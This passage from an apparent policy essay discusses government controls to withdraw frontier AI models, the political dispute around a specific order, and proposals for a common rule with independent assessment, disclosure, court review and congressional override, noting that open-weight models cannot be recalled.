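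A common rule would also make political motives easier to rule out. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified but need clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether security was the real reason for this order.

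There is more agreement about such a rule than the dispute suggests. Days before the controls began, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism. After the controls ended, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Conner would also let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

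Even a fair rule can only withdraw models that somebody still controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still limit these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Officials can no longer recall GLM-5.3, so withdrawing closed models would at most deprive attackers of any capabilities those models have beyond it.
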